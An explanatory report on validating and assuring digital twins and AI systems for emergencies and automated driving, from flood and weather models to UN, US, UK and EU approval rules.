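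The UK's Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo), which began in 2021, combines data from a water company, a telecoms company and an electricity network to show how a flood that disables one company's equipment would affect the others. No single company could work this out from its own records.

The hardest number to validate is the chance that equipment fails at a given depth of water, because companies have few records of such flooding. The project therefore used the structured judgement of engineers. These estimates are reasonable for deciding which substation to raise first, since an error that affects all substations alike barely changes their ranking. They are less suitable for deciding whether to order an evacuation, because that decision depends on the probabilities themselves.

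### Verification, validation and uncertainty

The National Academies distinguish three kinds of checking. *Verification* tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. *Validation* tests how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. *Uncertainty quantification* estimates how wrong the predictions could be and which parts of the model contribute most to the error. The Academies want all three to continue throughout a twin's life, because each update with new data changes the twin.

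For a flood twin, engineers can verify the program on a simple case with a known solution, such as water released from a dam into a straight channel. They can validate it by comparing its predictions with high-water marks from a past flood. Comparing the surrogate with the full simulation is closer to verification. If the surrogate is within 5 centimetres of the simulation and the simulation is a metre too low, the surrogate is also about a metre too low.

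Uncertainty is easy to underestimate when a twin contains learned parts. Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins*, split the variance of a simulated average into two terms:

total variance = variance from the learned parts + variance from the random runs

Suppose 100 runs predict the depth of water at a hospital door, and their average has a standard error of 3 centimetres. Retraining the surrogate on resampled versions of its training data might move that average by 25 centimetres. The total uncertainty is √(25² + 3²), or about 25 centimetres. Ten thousand runs would cut the standard error to 0.3 centimetres but leave the total almost unchanged. An ordinary confidence interval reflects only the random variation between runs, so it would understate the uncertainty.

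Ghasemloo and colleagues also score how much each learned part contributes, so a developer can see where to collect more data. They demonstrated the method on a contact centre. Resampling cannot reveal the effect of a flood that is missing from the training data, which is a serious limit for a flood twin.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography built a digital twin with no machine-learned components. It is meant to give early warning of tsunamis from the Cascadia subduction zone, off the Pacific coast of North America. A supercomputer solves the computationally demanding equations in advance. During an earthquake, the twin would use pressure readings from the seabed to work out in a fraction of a second how the seabed had moved, then forecast wave heights and their uncertainty.

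The team tested it on a simulated magnitude 8.7 earthquake with 600 hypothetical sensors. The twin reconstructed the movement of the seabed and the resulting waves from noisy readings. This is good evidence for the mathematical method, but weaker evidence that the twin would work in a real tsunami, because the sensor network does not exist and the simulated ocean followed the same equations the twin uses. No instrument readings exist from a great Cascadia earthquake, since the last one was in 1700.

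### Validating for a decision

Suppose that evacuating a district costs 2 million and avoids a loss of 50 million if the flood comes. Evacuation pays if

probability × 50 million > 2 million

which means a probability above 4%. Now compare two twins on different days.

| | Twin A | Twin B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of flooding | 2% | 30% |
| True probability | 6% | 60% |
| Error | 4 points | 30 points |
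| Advice | Stay | Evacuate |
| Better choice | Evacuate | Evacuate |

Twin A wrongly advises staying, which has an expected loss of 3 million, compared with a cost of 2 million for leaving. Twin B correctly advises leaving, although its squared error, a common basis for scoring probability forecasts, is 56 times as large. High average accuracy therefore does not show that a twin is fit for this decision. The city needs to know whether the twin puts storms on the correct side of the 4% threshold for leaving.

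Other decisions have different thresholds. If moving ambulances to higher ground costs 20,000 and avoids a loss of 2 million, it is worth doing when the probability of that loss is above 1%. Shutting down a factory for 10 million to avoid a loss of 20 million is worth doing only above 50%. A twin whose probability estimates are reliable around 50% but poor below 5% would be good enough for the factory decision and dangerous for the other two, so a twin can only be validated for particular decisions. Chen and colleagues find that researchers commonly judge surrogates by their accuracy on stored data and seldom by whether they improve decisions.

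Small probabilities are also difficult to estimate from a few runs. Forecasters usually run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that each represent a possible outcome, and count how many contain the event. If the true probability of a flood is 6% and the ensemble is perfect but has only 50 members, there is a 19% chance that at most one member contains the flood. The planners would then see an estimate of 2% or less and stay. With 1,000 members, the chance of an estimate at or below the 4% threshold falls under 1%. Adding members does not correct bias in the model.

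Checking a twin's flood forecasts against what happened can take decades. If the twin predicts a 2% chance of flooding for each of 75 storms and no flood follows, planners can rule out a true rate above 4% with 95% confidence. A district that gets two such storms a year would need nearly 40 years to collect that many results. The developer therefore has to pool results from many districts and argue that the twin performs similarly in all of them.

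### The assurance case for UK airspace

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, developed a method called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance. It uses a version of Goal Structuring Notation in which the top goal can be something other than safety, such as fairness or accuracy. The method and its open-source software are aimed partly at researchers who have never written a safety case.

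*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a twin of the airspace managed by the London Area Control Centre. The institute built the twin with the University of Exeter and NATS, the country's main air traffic control provider, to train and test AI controllers. The twin is not used in emergencies, but its assurance case is a useful model for twins that are.

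The goal is that the twin has "sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses". Accuracy means how closely its output matches recorded data. Fidelity means how realistically it represents the airspace, including whether anything relevant is missing. The argument has four strategies, which follow the data through the system:

1. The processed data match the real world.
2. The virtual airspace, when it replays recorded flights, matches the processed data.
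3. The predicted flight paths match the replay.
4. The AI controllers that use the twin receive what they need from it.

Each step has its own reference for what is correct, so engineers can find which step introduced an error. A flood twin could use the same order. If its replay of a past flood already disagrees with the gauges, improving the surrogate will not help.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that adds learned corrections to a standard physical model of how aircraft climb and descend. In a test on one week of July 2019, these corrections reduced the average error in the rate of descent of Boeing 737-800s from 1,009 to 566 feet per minute. According to Keane and colleagues, the training data came from July to September of that year, so the result does not show how the twin performs in another season or after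 airlines change their procedures.

In another test, the twin reproduced 31 exercises from the course for trainee controllers. Instructors said that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically would have a negligible effect on the conflicts between aircraft, and the average error in every exercise was well below both limits. These thresholds suit training because they come from people who know which errors would change an exercise, but they would not suit live control. Aircraft at similar heights must stay 5 nautical miles apart, and if the twin misplaced two of them by 2.5 nautical miles in opposite directions, it could show a safe gap where none existed. The averages could also conceal a few badly simulated aircraft, so Keane and colleagues propose checking the largest error on each flight path.

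The twin has a stated operating domain. The team excludes emergency, police and military flights from its data, and the twin cannot yet represent holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait to land. This matters little for routine training, but a storm that closes an airport would put many aircraft into holding patterns. Keane and colleagues want the twin, once it runs on live data, to warn users when conditions leave the domain. They do not yet claim to have assured the twin, but their case lists the evidence the team has to produce, which is useful to a regulator.

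### Floods that are missing from the record

A once-in-100-years flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The probability that a 40-year record contains none is

0.99⁴⁰ = 0.67

Two-thirds of rivers with such a record have no example of the flood that their defences are often meant to withstand. About 6% have two or more, and their records make the flood look more common than it is. A record would need to cover roughly 300 years to have a 95% chance of containing at least one such flood.

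Older evidence can help estimate extreme floods. The official flood statistics for the Ahr relied on a gauge record that began in the 1940s, so they left out the great floods of 1804 and 1910, which local chronicles described. Historical marks and sediments are imprecise, but they are much more informative about a huge flood than no record at all. Climate change makes estimation harder still, because a once-in-100-years flood can become more frequent while engineers are still estimating its size.

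The other remedy is to pool data from many places. A thousand independent rivers would have about 400 such floods in 40 years, although neighbouring rivers tend to flood together. Google's river-forecasting model learns from more than 5,000 gauges. Its evaluation, published in *Nature* in 2024, covered floods expected at least once every ten years on average, but a planner deciding on a mass evacuation may face a much rarer flood.

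### AI weather models and unseen extremes

A storm twin usually starts from a weather forecast, and learned models increasingly produce these forecasts. Many of these models train on a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested what happens when a storm is stronger than any in the training data. They call such events *gray swans*, meaning they are physically possible but absent from the record.

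The team trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet on all the data from 1979 to 2015. They trained a second version without any sample that had a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals. This excluded roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, because stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre. A third version left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. The team tested all three on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

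The versions trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without them predicted pressures barely below 980 hectopascals, whereas a Category 5 storm falls below 970. When it started from a cyclone that was already very strong, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm.

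The usual tests did not reveal the problem. The weakened version forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the others, so a developer who relied on those scores would have approved it. Checking the physics would not have revealed it either, because both the full and the weakened versions produced forecasts that violated the expected balance between wind and pressure near the centre of a cyclone.

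Two further versions were trained without the strong cyclones of just one ocean, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They did much better in that ocean than the version trained without any strong cyclones, so the model could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another. A later case supports this. In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours, when the most in the training data for that area was 33. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI models predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while a third predicted less than 33. The training data contained similar storms with as much rain or more in other regions, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

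For each emergency that a twin must handle, the developer can search the training data for events of the same physical type, anywhere in the world, that were at least as strong. If there are any, the learned model may cope, and the developer can test it on similar cases. If there are none, planners should rely on a physical model for that emergency.

The advantage of physical models over AI models in predicting extremes is less certain than it seemed in early 2026. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and found that the physical model was consistently better on record-breaking events. According to Physics World, the test set included 162,751 heat records from 2020 alone. In the University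 of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the AI models behave as if they had an "implicit ceiling" at past values.

Two papers from October 2026 challenge the comparison. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking depends on the score. Zhang also led the earlier study. The physical model tends to win when the score covers only occasions when a record occurred. That test ignores false alarms, so a model that predicted a record every day would do well on it. When the score also counts false alarms, the AI models generally win. Their errors are mostly missed extremes, while the physical model's are mostly false alarms.

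An evacuation planner should consider costs before accepting either ranking. In the example, failing to evacuate before a flood (a miss) wastes 48 million and evacuating unnecessarily (a false alarm) wastes 2 million, so a miss is 24 times as bad. One of the scores that Biegert and colleagues examined penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, whereas the city needs a score that penalises misses far more heavily.

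Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also object that the AI models in the earlier study produce a single forecast, which their training pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes, and that average is rarely extreme. Comparing ensembles is a fairer test, and the newer AI models clearly did better on it. The table shows the results for record-breaking heat over land in 2022.

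| Forecast | Records hotter than every ensemble member | Actual records per record forecast, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| The same, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |

The uncorrected physical ensemble predicted too few records. If a flood forecast had the same bias, a predicted 3% chance would mean about 4.4%, and the planners would wrongly decide to stay. The AI ensembles were nearly unbiased, but they still missed between about a tenth and a fifth of the records entirely, and the result covers only one year and one kind of extreme. Many of the records were probably ordinary for a hotter place, so the test does not show how the ensembles would perform on an event with no precedent anywhere.

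AI forecasts of cyclones also improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's model FGN predicted locations better than the ECMWF ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still underestimated the strongest winds. A related model, WeatherNext Cyclones, largely overcame this weakness by also learning from measurements of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that WeatherNext Cyclones had an average position error of 230 kilometres five days ahead, against 370 for the ECMWF ensemble, and predicted wind strength better than a specialised American hurricane model. It can produce ensembles of 1,000 members, which helps it estimate small probabilities. But nobody has repeated the 2025 experiment on it by withholding the strongest cyclones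 from its training data, so its good record is mostly on storms that resemble earlier ones.

### Keeping planners from trusting it too much

In 1997 the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The city prepared for two or three feet more, but the river reached 54 feet and flooded most of the city. An error of 10% was not unusual for such forecasts, but many people had treated the single number as an upper limit. A digital twin with a street-level map can encourage the same mistake, because a flood edge drawn between two houses looks more certain than it is. The twin should show the probability of flooding for each street and mark the streets where a plausible error would change the advice.

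Rehearsal is the best way to find out how planners use a digital twin. The team picks a past storm, gives the twin only the data available at the time, and asks the planners to decide hour by hour. It repeats the exercise without data from the gauges that failed in the real flood, and again with a deliberately wrong prediction to see whether anyone notices. Comparing these decisions with the decisions of planners who have only the ordinary forecast would show whether the twin helps. The exercises have to include threatening storms that caused no flood, because otherwise planners learn that evacuation is always right.

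Past disasters do not include the worst possible ones, so teams also need invented storms. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their simulation, the storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Zhang's institute, KIT (2026), suggests adding simulated extremes to the training data as well. If a learned weather model generates the storms, they may share its weaknesses, so a physical model should reproduce a sample of them. An invented storm also has no known frequency, so planners can use it to show that an evacuation plan would fail, but not to judge whether tonight's probability is above 4%.

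Simple physical checks catch some errors during an emergency. If 100 millimetres of rain falls on a catchment of 200 square kilometres, the surrogate must account for 20 million cubic metres of water. A program can add up the water the surrogate puts in the river, on the land and in the soil, and raise an alarm if several million cubic metres are missing. But the cyclone experiment showed that a physical check does not necessarily separate good forecasts from bad ones, so developers should test each check on known failures before relying on it.

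Finally, the assurance case should state when planners must stop using the twin. For a flood twin, the conditions might be:

- The forecast river level is above the highest level in the surrogate's training runs.
- More than a third of the gauges upstream have stopped reporting.
- A levee or dam has failed, and nobody has updated the terrain.
- The twin has received no new data for an hour.

Each condition needs a fallback that works without the twin, such as printed maps from full physical simulations and a rule to evacuate everyone below a certain height. Using these maps will lead to some unnecessary evacuations. If an evacuation costs 2 million and failing to evacuate before a flood costs 50 million, a city would break even with 24 unnecessary evacuations for each necessary one, though residents may stop responding long before that.

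## Who accepts the case: approval, audit and law

A city usually decides for itself whether the flood digital twin it uses is good enough, but a company that wants to run driverless cars on public roads often needs outside approval. Countries arrange this approval in three main ways.

Under *approval before sale*, which the car industry calls type approval, a government authority examines the car and its evidence and must approve the car before the manufacturer may sell it. The EU and Japan use this system. Under *self-certification*, the American federal system, the manufacturer declares that its car meets the safety standards and starts selling it, and the regulator intervenes if something goes wrong. Under an *operating permit* system, as in California, a state agency decides whether a company may run its cars on the state's roads.

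| | Approval before sale | Self-certification | Operating permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the car may drive | Approval authority | Manufacturer | State agency |
| What the reviewer sees beforehand | The safety case, the company's safety management and test results | Nothing, unless it asks | A description of the safety case, test mileage, reports of crashes and hard braking |
| What the reviewer sees afterwards | The manufacturer's incident reports | Crash reports and answers to its investigations | Regular reports from the operator |
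| Main power | Refuse or withdraw approval | Force a recall | Refuse, restrict or suspend the permit |

American federal standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none covers how an automated system drives. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully certify that a car meets the standards even if it steers between traffic cones. NHTSA can treat that behaviour as a defect, but only once it has evidence of it. This works reasonably well for faults that show up often and harm few people, but the first evidence of a rare fault may be a death.

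An approval authority can see much more, but its small team has only months to judge what hundreds of engineers built over years, so its judgment depends heavily on which parts it chooses to examine.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Governments agree on common vehicle rules in a UN forum in Geneva. On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted two texts on automated driving with essentially the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and an approval from one participating country counts in the others. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a non-binding template that each country can write into its own law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. GlobalAutoRegs records that the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain were among those voting for the template. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia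 abstained.

Regulation 185 does not apply yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. A country can accept the regulation but delay applying it.

The rules cover systems that do all the driving within a stated operating domain, including Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, and comments from carmakers describe the draft in some detail. A manufacturer has to do five things:

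1. **Run a safety management system.** This covers how the company finds and controls risks from development until the last car leaves the road. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically.
2. **Test in three ways.** The manufacturer combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and has to show that its simulation is credible.
3. **Write a safety case.** The case describes the system and its operating domain, and sets out claims, arguments and evidence that it poses no unreasonable risk. Someone independent has to review it.
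4. **Submit to assessment.** The authority or its assessor examines the safety case and the test methods, and may run its own confirmatory tests.
5. **Monitor and report.** After release, the manufacturer tracks how the cars perform, investigates incidents and reports serious ones. Each car also carries a recorder for safety-related data.

A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The performance requirements are broad. For example, the car must comply with traffic rules, and its driving must not cause a collision.

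For the closed freeway lane, a manufacturer would have to identify the hazard and support a claim about it with tests. An assessor could then ask where the limit of one entry in 30,000 came from, or stage a closure on a test track, with debris in the open lane. But the rules contain no such limit, so one authority could accept one in 30,000 while another accepts one in 3,000. Approvals carry over between countries, which gives a manufacturer some reason to apply to the more lenient authority.

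The authority that accepts a foreign approval may also know little about the car. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also applied to authorities in countries that receive approvals, and Britain answered that they applied only to those that grant them. A car approved on the basis of one country's traffic cones could then drive in a country that marks roadworks differently. The receiving authority should at least check that the safety case covers local signs and road layouts.

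The draft's thresholds for reporting an incident have a similar weakness. They include injuries that need medical attention and damage that needs a tow truck. A car that enters a closed lane and drives past road workers without touching anyone meets neither, so a rule based on those thresholds alone would miss the entries that led California to act.

### The competent and careful driver

The rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. To test this, engineers need a model of such a driver that they can simulate. The older UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, describes two. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tests whether those models meet that description.

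The choice of model can decide whether a system passes, since the reference drivers compared earlier avoided different shares of the same simulated crashes.

A different approach is to measure good driving directly. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) points to a method in which expert assessors ride along and record their opinion of a person's driving. Measurements of the driving, such as the gaps the driver keeps, then provide acceptable ranges. This could capture habits that prevent conflicts, which a model of emergency braking leaves out. But ordinary test drives contain few emergencies, so the method provides little evidence of how a competent driver handles one.

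Regulators have not chosen between these approaches. Under guidance Britain proposed in May 2026, manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard, using either a reference driver or measures of behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). That is sensible while the science is unsettled, but it lets each company choose the benchmark it is judged against. An assessor should ask for results against several driver models and for the company's reason for preferring one.

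The guidance may also arrive late. The UN forum could adopt it in March 2027, weeks after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

### What the next phase has to settle

The drafting group has listed gaps to address in its second phase, which runs until 2029. Several of them match failures that had already happened on the road. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the papers.

- **Remote assistance.** Britain wants the group to consider what a car must do when it expects help from a control centre and none comes. Cars in San Francisco faced this situation when the traffic lights went dark.
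- **Stopping places.** The group postponed the question of how to treat a collision that happens because a car has stopped in a bad place.
- **Emergency vehicles and police.** The work list includes how cars respond to both.
- **Updates.** The group has to decide which software changes are large enough to matter for an approval. If the threshold is too high, a retrained model could introduce new errors under an old approval. If it is too low, companies may delay useful repairs.
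- **Driving systems from suppliers.** A supplier might obtain approval for a driving system separately from the car. Authorities would repeat fewer assessments, but the supplier could withhold information from the carmaker, and it would be less clear who is legally responsible.
- **End-to-end models.** The group will discuss whether they need requirements of their own.

Britain also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them, and some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. An authority could therefore approve a car without checking one of the requirements.

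China published a mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026, without waiting for the second phase, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative had earlier told the UN group that the country's rule would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

### The United States

Global Technical Regulation 26 does not change American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that supports such a text is expected to start its own process for adopting it and must notify the UN forum if it decides it cannot. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text.

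Congress has considered its own safety-case rule. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act on 5 February 2026 (U.S. Congress, *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research In Vehicle Evolution Act*, 2026). The January discussion draft would require a manufacturer to complete a safety case for each version of its driving system and give it to the government on request, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The case would have to explain, among other things, how the car recognises the limits of its operating domain and responds to emergency vehicles and school buses. Nobody would have to approve the case before the car went on sale.

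Requiring a separate safety case for each version is a good idea, because Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update. More controversially, once a manufacturer had developed a safety case, no state could in return prohibit the sale of its vehicles. Sidley notes that a state might still be able to revoke an existing operating licence, so it is unclear how much of California's permit system would survive.

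Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, reported on 17 June that the responsible House committee had not reached agreement on the bill. Earlier versions failed after 2017 and 2021, and this one lapses unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Legislation on driverless trucks had advanced further. On 22 May another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would require a safety case showing that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. That bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate.

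NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a docket for comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to keep it open for a year. Possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, emergency responders and roadworks. Companies would not have to follow the updated guidance, but it might influence what courts and state regulators expect of them.

The states currently fill much of this gap, in very different ways. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares nine states and the District of Columbia. Georgia and North Carolina ask for little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also ask for some crash reporting and a plan for dealing with the police. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require authorisation before a company operates. Wyoming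 only encourages companies to tell the state before they arrive. Several states, including Texas and Arizona, forbid cities to add their own rules, so a mayor there could not impose the conditions that San Francisco's mayor asked California for.

California asks for the most. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules it adopted in 2026, an applicant has to supply:

- at least 50,000 test miles on public roads across the intended operating domain, or 500,000 with a driver and another 500,000 without one for heavy trucks
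- a description of its safety case that covers faults, insufficient performance, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations
- reports of crashes and hard braking and, for driverless cars, of vehicles that became immobilised

The agency can ask for more information and consult outside experts. A company that wants to change its operating conditions, for example by adding roads, has to update the safety case and usually drive another 25,000 miles.

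These mileages prove very little by themselves. At 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, the human rate given earlier, average drivers would cover 50,000 miles without a police-reported crash 85% of the time. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a clean record about one time in five. Testing to the minimum can expose a car that is plainly not ready, but the permit has to rest on the safety case, and the rules require only a description of it. The agency's power to act after release is probably more useful, since it used that power to take Waymo off the freeways within days.

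### The United Kingdom

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as able to drive itself safely and names a company that remains responsible for how it drives. An operator that runs cars with nobody in charge on board also needs a licence. Regulators can later investigate and fine the company, and can restrict or withdraw the authorisation.

The Act requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, which officials use to judge each vehicle. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with them than without them. The second aim matters because a fleet can drive carefully and still make the roads less safe, for example by blocking ambulances. Neither aim sets a numerical threshold, so assessments depend heavily on how the principles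 are worded.

The Act also makes it a crime for the responsible company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety. A company that left part of a crash out of its report, as Cruise did, could therefore be prosecuted under the same law that authorised its cars. American prosecutors had to use a general law on false reports against Cruise.

Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects Britain to use the UN rules for the technical side of approval and to keep its own authorisation and licensing system. Much of the detailed legislation was still to come in July 2026, and the government has been aiming to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

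### Power grids and emergency twins

For electricity, the EU's AI Act is the main new law. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water, or in managing road traffic. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. They also have to report within two days if a system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027.

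Under the Act, providers of AI for infrastructure assess their own systems against the requirements, without an outside body, and register them with national authorities. The definition of a safety component is also narrow. It is meant to cover systems that protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A model that warns of an overloaded transformer fits this description. A tool that balances the grid every few minutes fits less well, because balancing is part of the grid's normal operation, although a mistake by that tool could do more damage. Systems already in use before the start date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so operators need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change.

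Swissgrid's Optimizer runs outside the EU, so the Act probably does not apply to it directly. In North America, NERC and its regional bodies audit grid operators against the mandatory reliability standards every few years, but they do not approve the models that operators use.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars. The EU has to work them into its vehicle rules instead.

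No authority in the EU, Britain or the United States has to approve a flood or storm twin before planners use it. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that set priorities for sending out police, fire crews or ambulances, so a twin that ranks streets for rescue could fall under the Act. A twin that only predicts water levels would not, even if a city evacuates thousands of people because of its predictions. The EU's floods directive requires governments to produce flood maps and plans but sets no accuracy requirements for a live twin. For flood-insurance maps, the American emergency agency FEMA accepts only computer models that meet its minimum requirements, but those requirements do not cover forecasts made during a storm.

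The city is therefore the only reviewer most emergency-planning twins will have, and it often lacks the specialists to review them. It can still put requirements in the contract, such as tests at the city's own decision thresholds, conditions for switching the twin off and a review by an outside hydrologist. Several cities could share the cost of that review.

### Self-certification and secrecy

Carmakers accept safety cases but do not want an authority to approve them before sale. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers that sell cars in the United States, supported adopting the UN template but opposed making much of it American law. It says nobody can yet measure a competent and careful driver, no system can promise never to cause a collision, and a duty to cover every "reasonably foreseeable" situation is open-ended. It also says no government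 has the expertise to review safety cases in the depth the draft expects, so reviews would delay cars that could save lives.

The complaint about expertise is the strongest of these. A reviewer who cannot follow the argument adds delay and a false sense of security, as the independent adviser on the Nimrod case showed. But this is a reason to train reviewers and have them examine the most dangerous hazards first. The complaint about measurement is weaker, because the Alliance's preferred alternative, the "absence of unreasonable risk", is no easier to measure. NHTSA has acknowledged that the data and methods for performance standards do not yet exist, so manufacturers that self-certify have little to certify against.

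Safety groups object to companies judging themselves. Brooks (2026), director of the consumer organisation Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee that the SELF DRIVE Act's safety case was a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". "Never" is an overstatement, because the January draft let the government demand the document, although the public would not see it. Brooks wants binding minimum standards, independent review and a vision test, and wants states and courts to keep their powers. A vision test would be fairly easy to write and would identify clearly unfit cars, but a pass would prove much less than a failure, because rare failures happen in situations that the test leaves out.

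Companies also have reasons to keep safety cases secret. The Alliance argues that a safety case reveals years of engineering to anyone who reads it, and that an assessor who has seen one company's system may judge a competitor's by it. It also fears American lawsuits, in which opponents can demand internal documents. A good safety case lists its own weak points, so if every unresolved defeater can be used as evidence in court, engineers will be tempted to write fewer of them down. Aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by protecting some safety information that airlines report voluntarily.

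None of this justifies keeping everything secret. A company can disclose that its car may enter at most one closed lane in 30,000 without revealing anything about the car's neural network. It could give regulators the full case in confidence and publish its main acceptance criteria, its results for each major hazard and the name of whoever reviewed them. Waymo already publishes its crash record and could also publish its release targets.

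Independent audits have so far been partial. In 2021 Motional had the German testing firm TÜV SÜD assess its cars before it tested them near Las Vegas with an empty driver's seat. Waymo announced in late 2025 that outside auditors had reviewed its safety case and remote assistance programmes. Such a review can show that a company has a sensible process and follows it, but it does not retest the cars on a particular hazard. A few months after the announcement, Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes. IIHS checked Waymo's crash statistics independently, but it had to use mileage that Waymo supplied.

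An audit would be much more informative if the auditor chose which hazard to examine. The auditor could pick closed lanes, for example, and check the cars' logs against the road authority's records itself. The company would have to share its driving logs with one outside team under a confidentiality agreement, but would not have to reveal how its software works.
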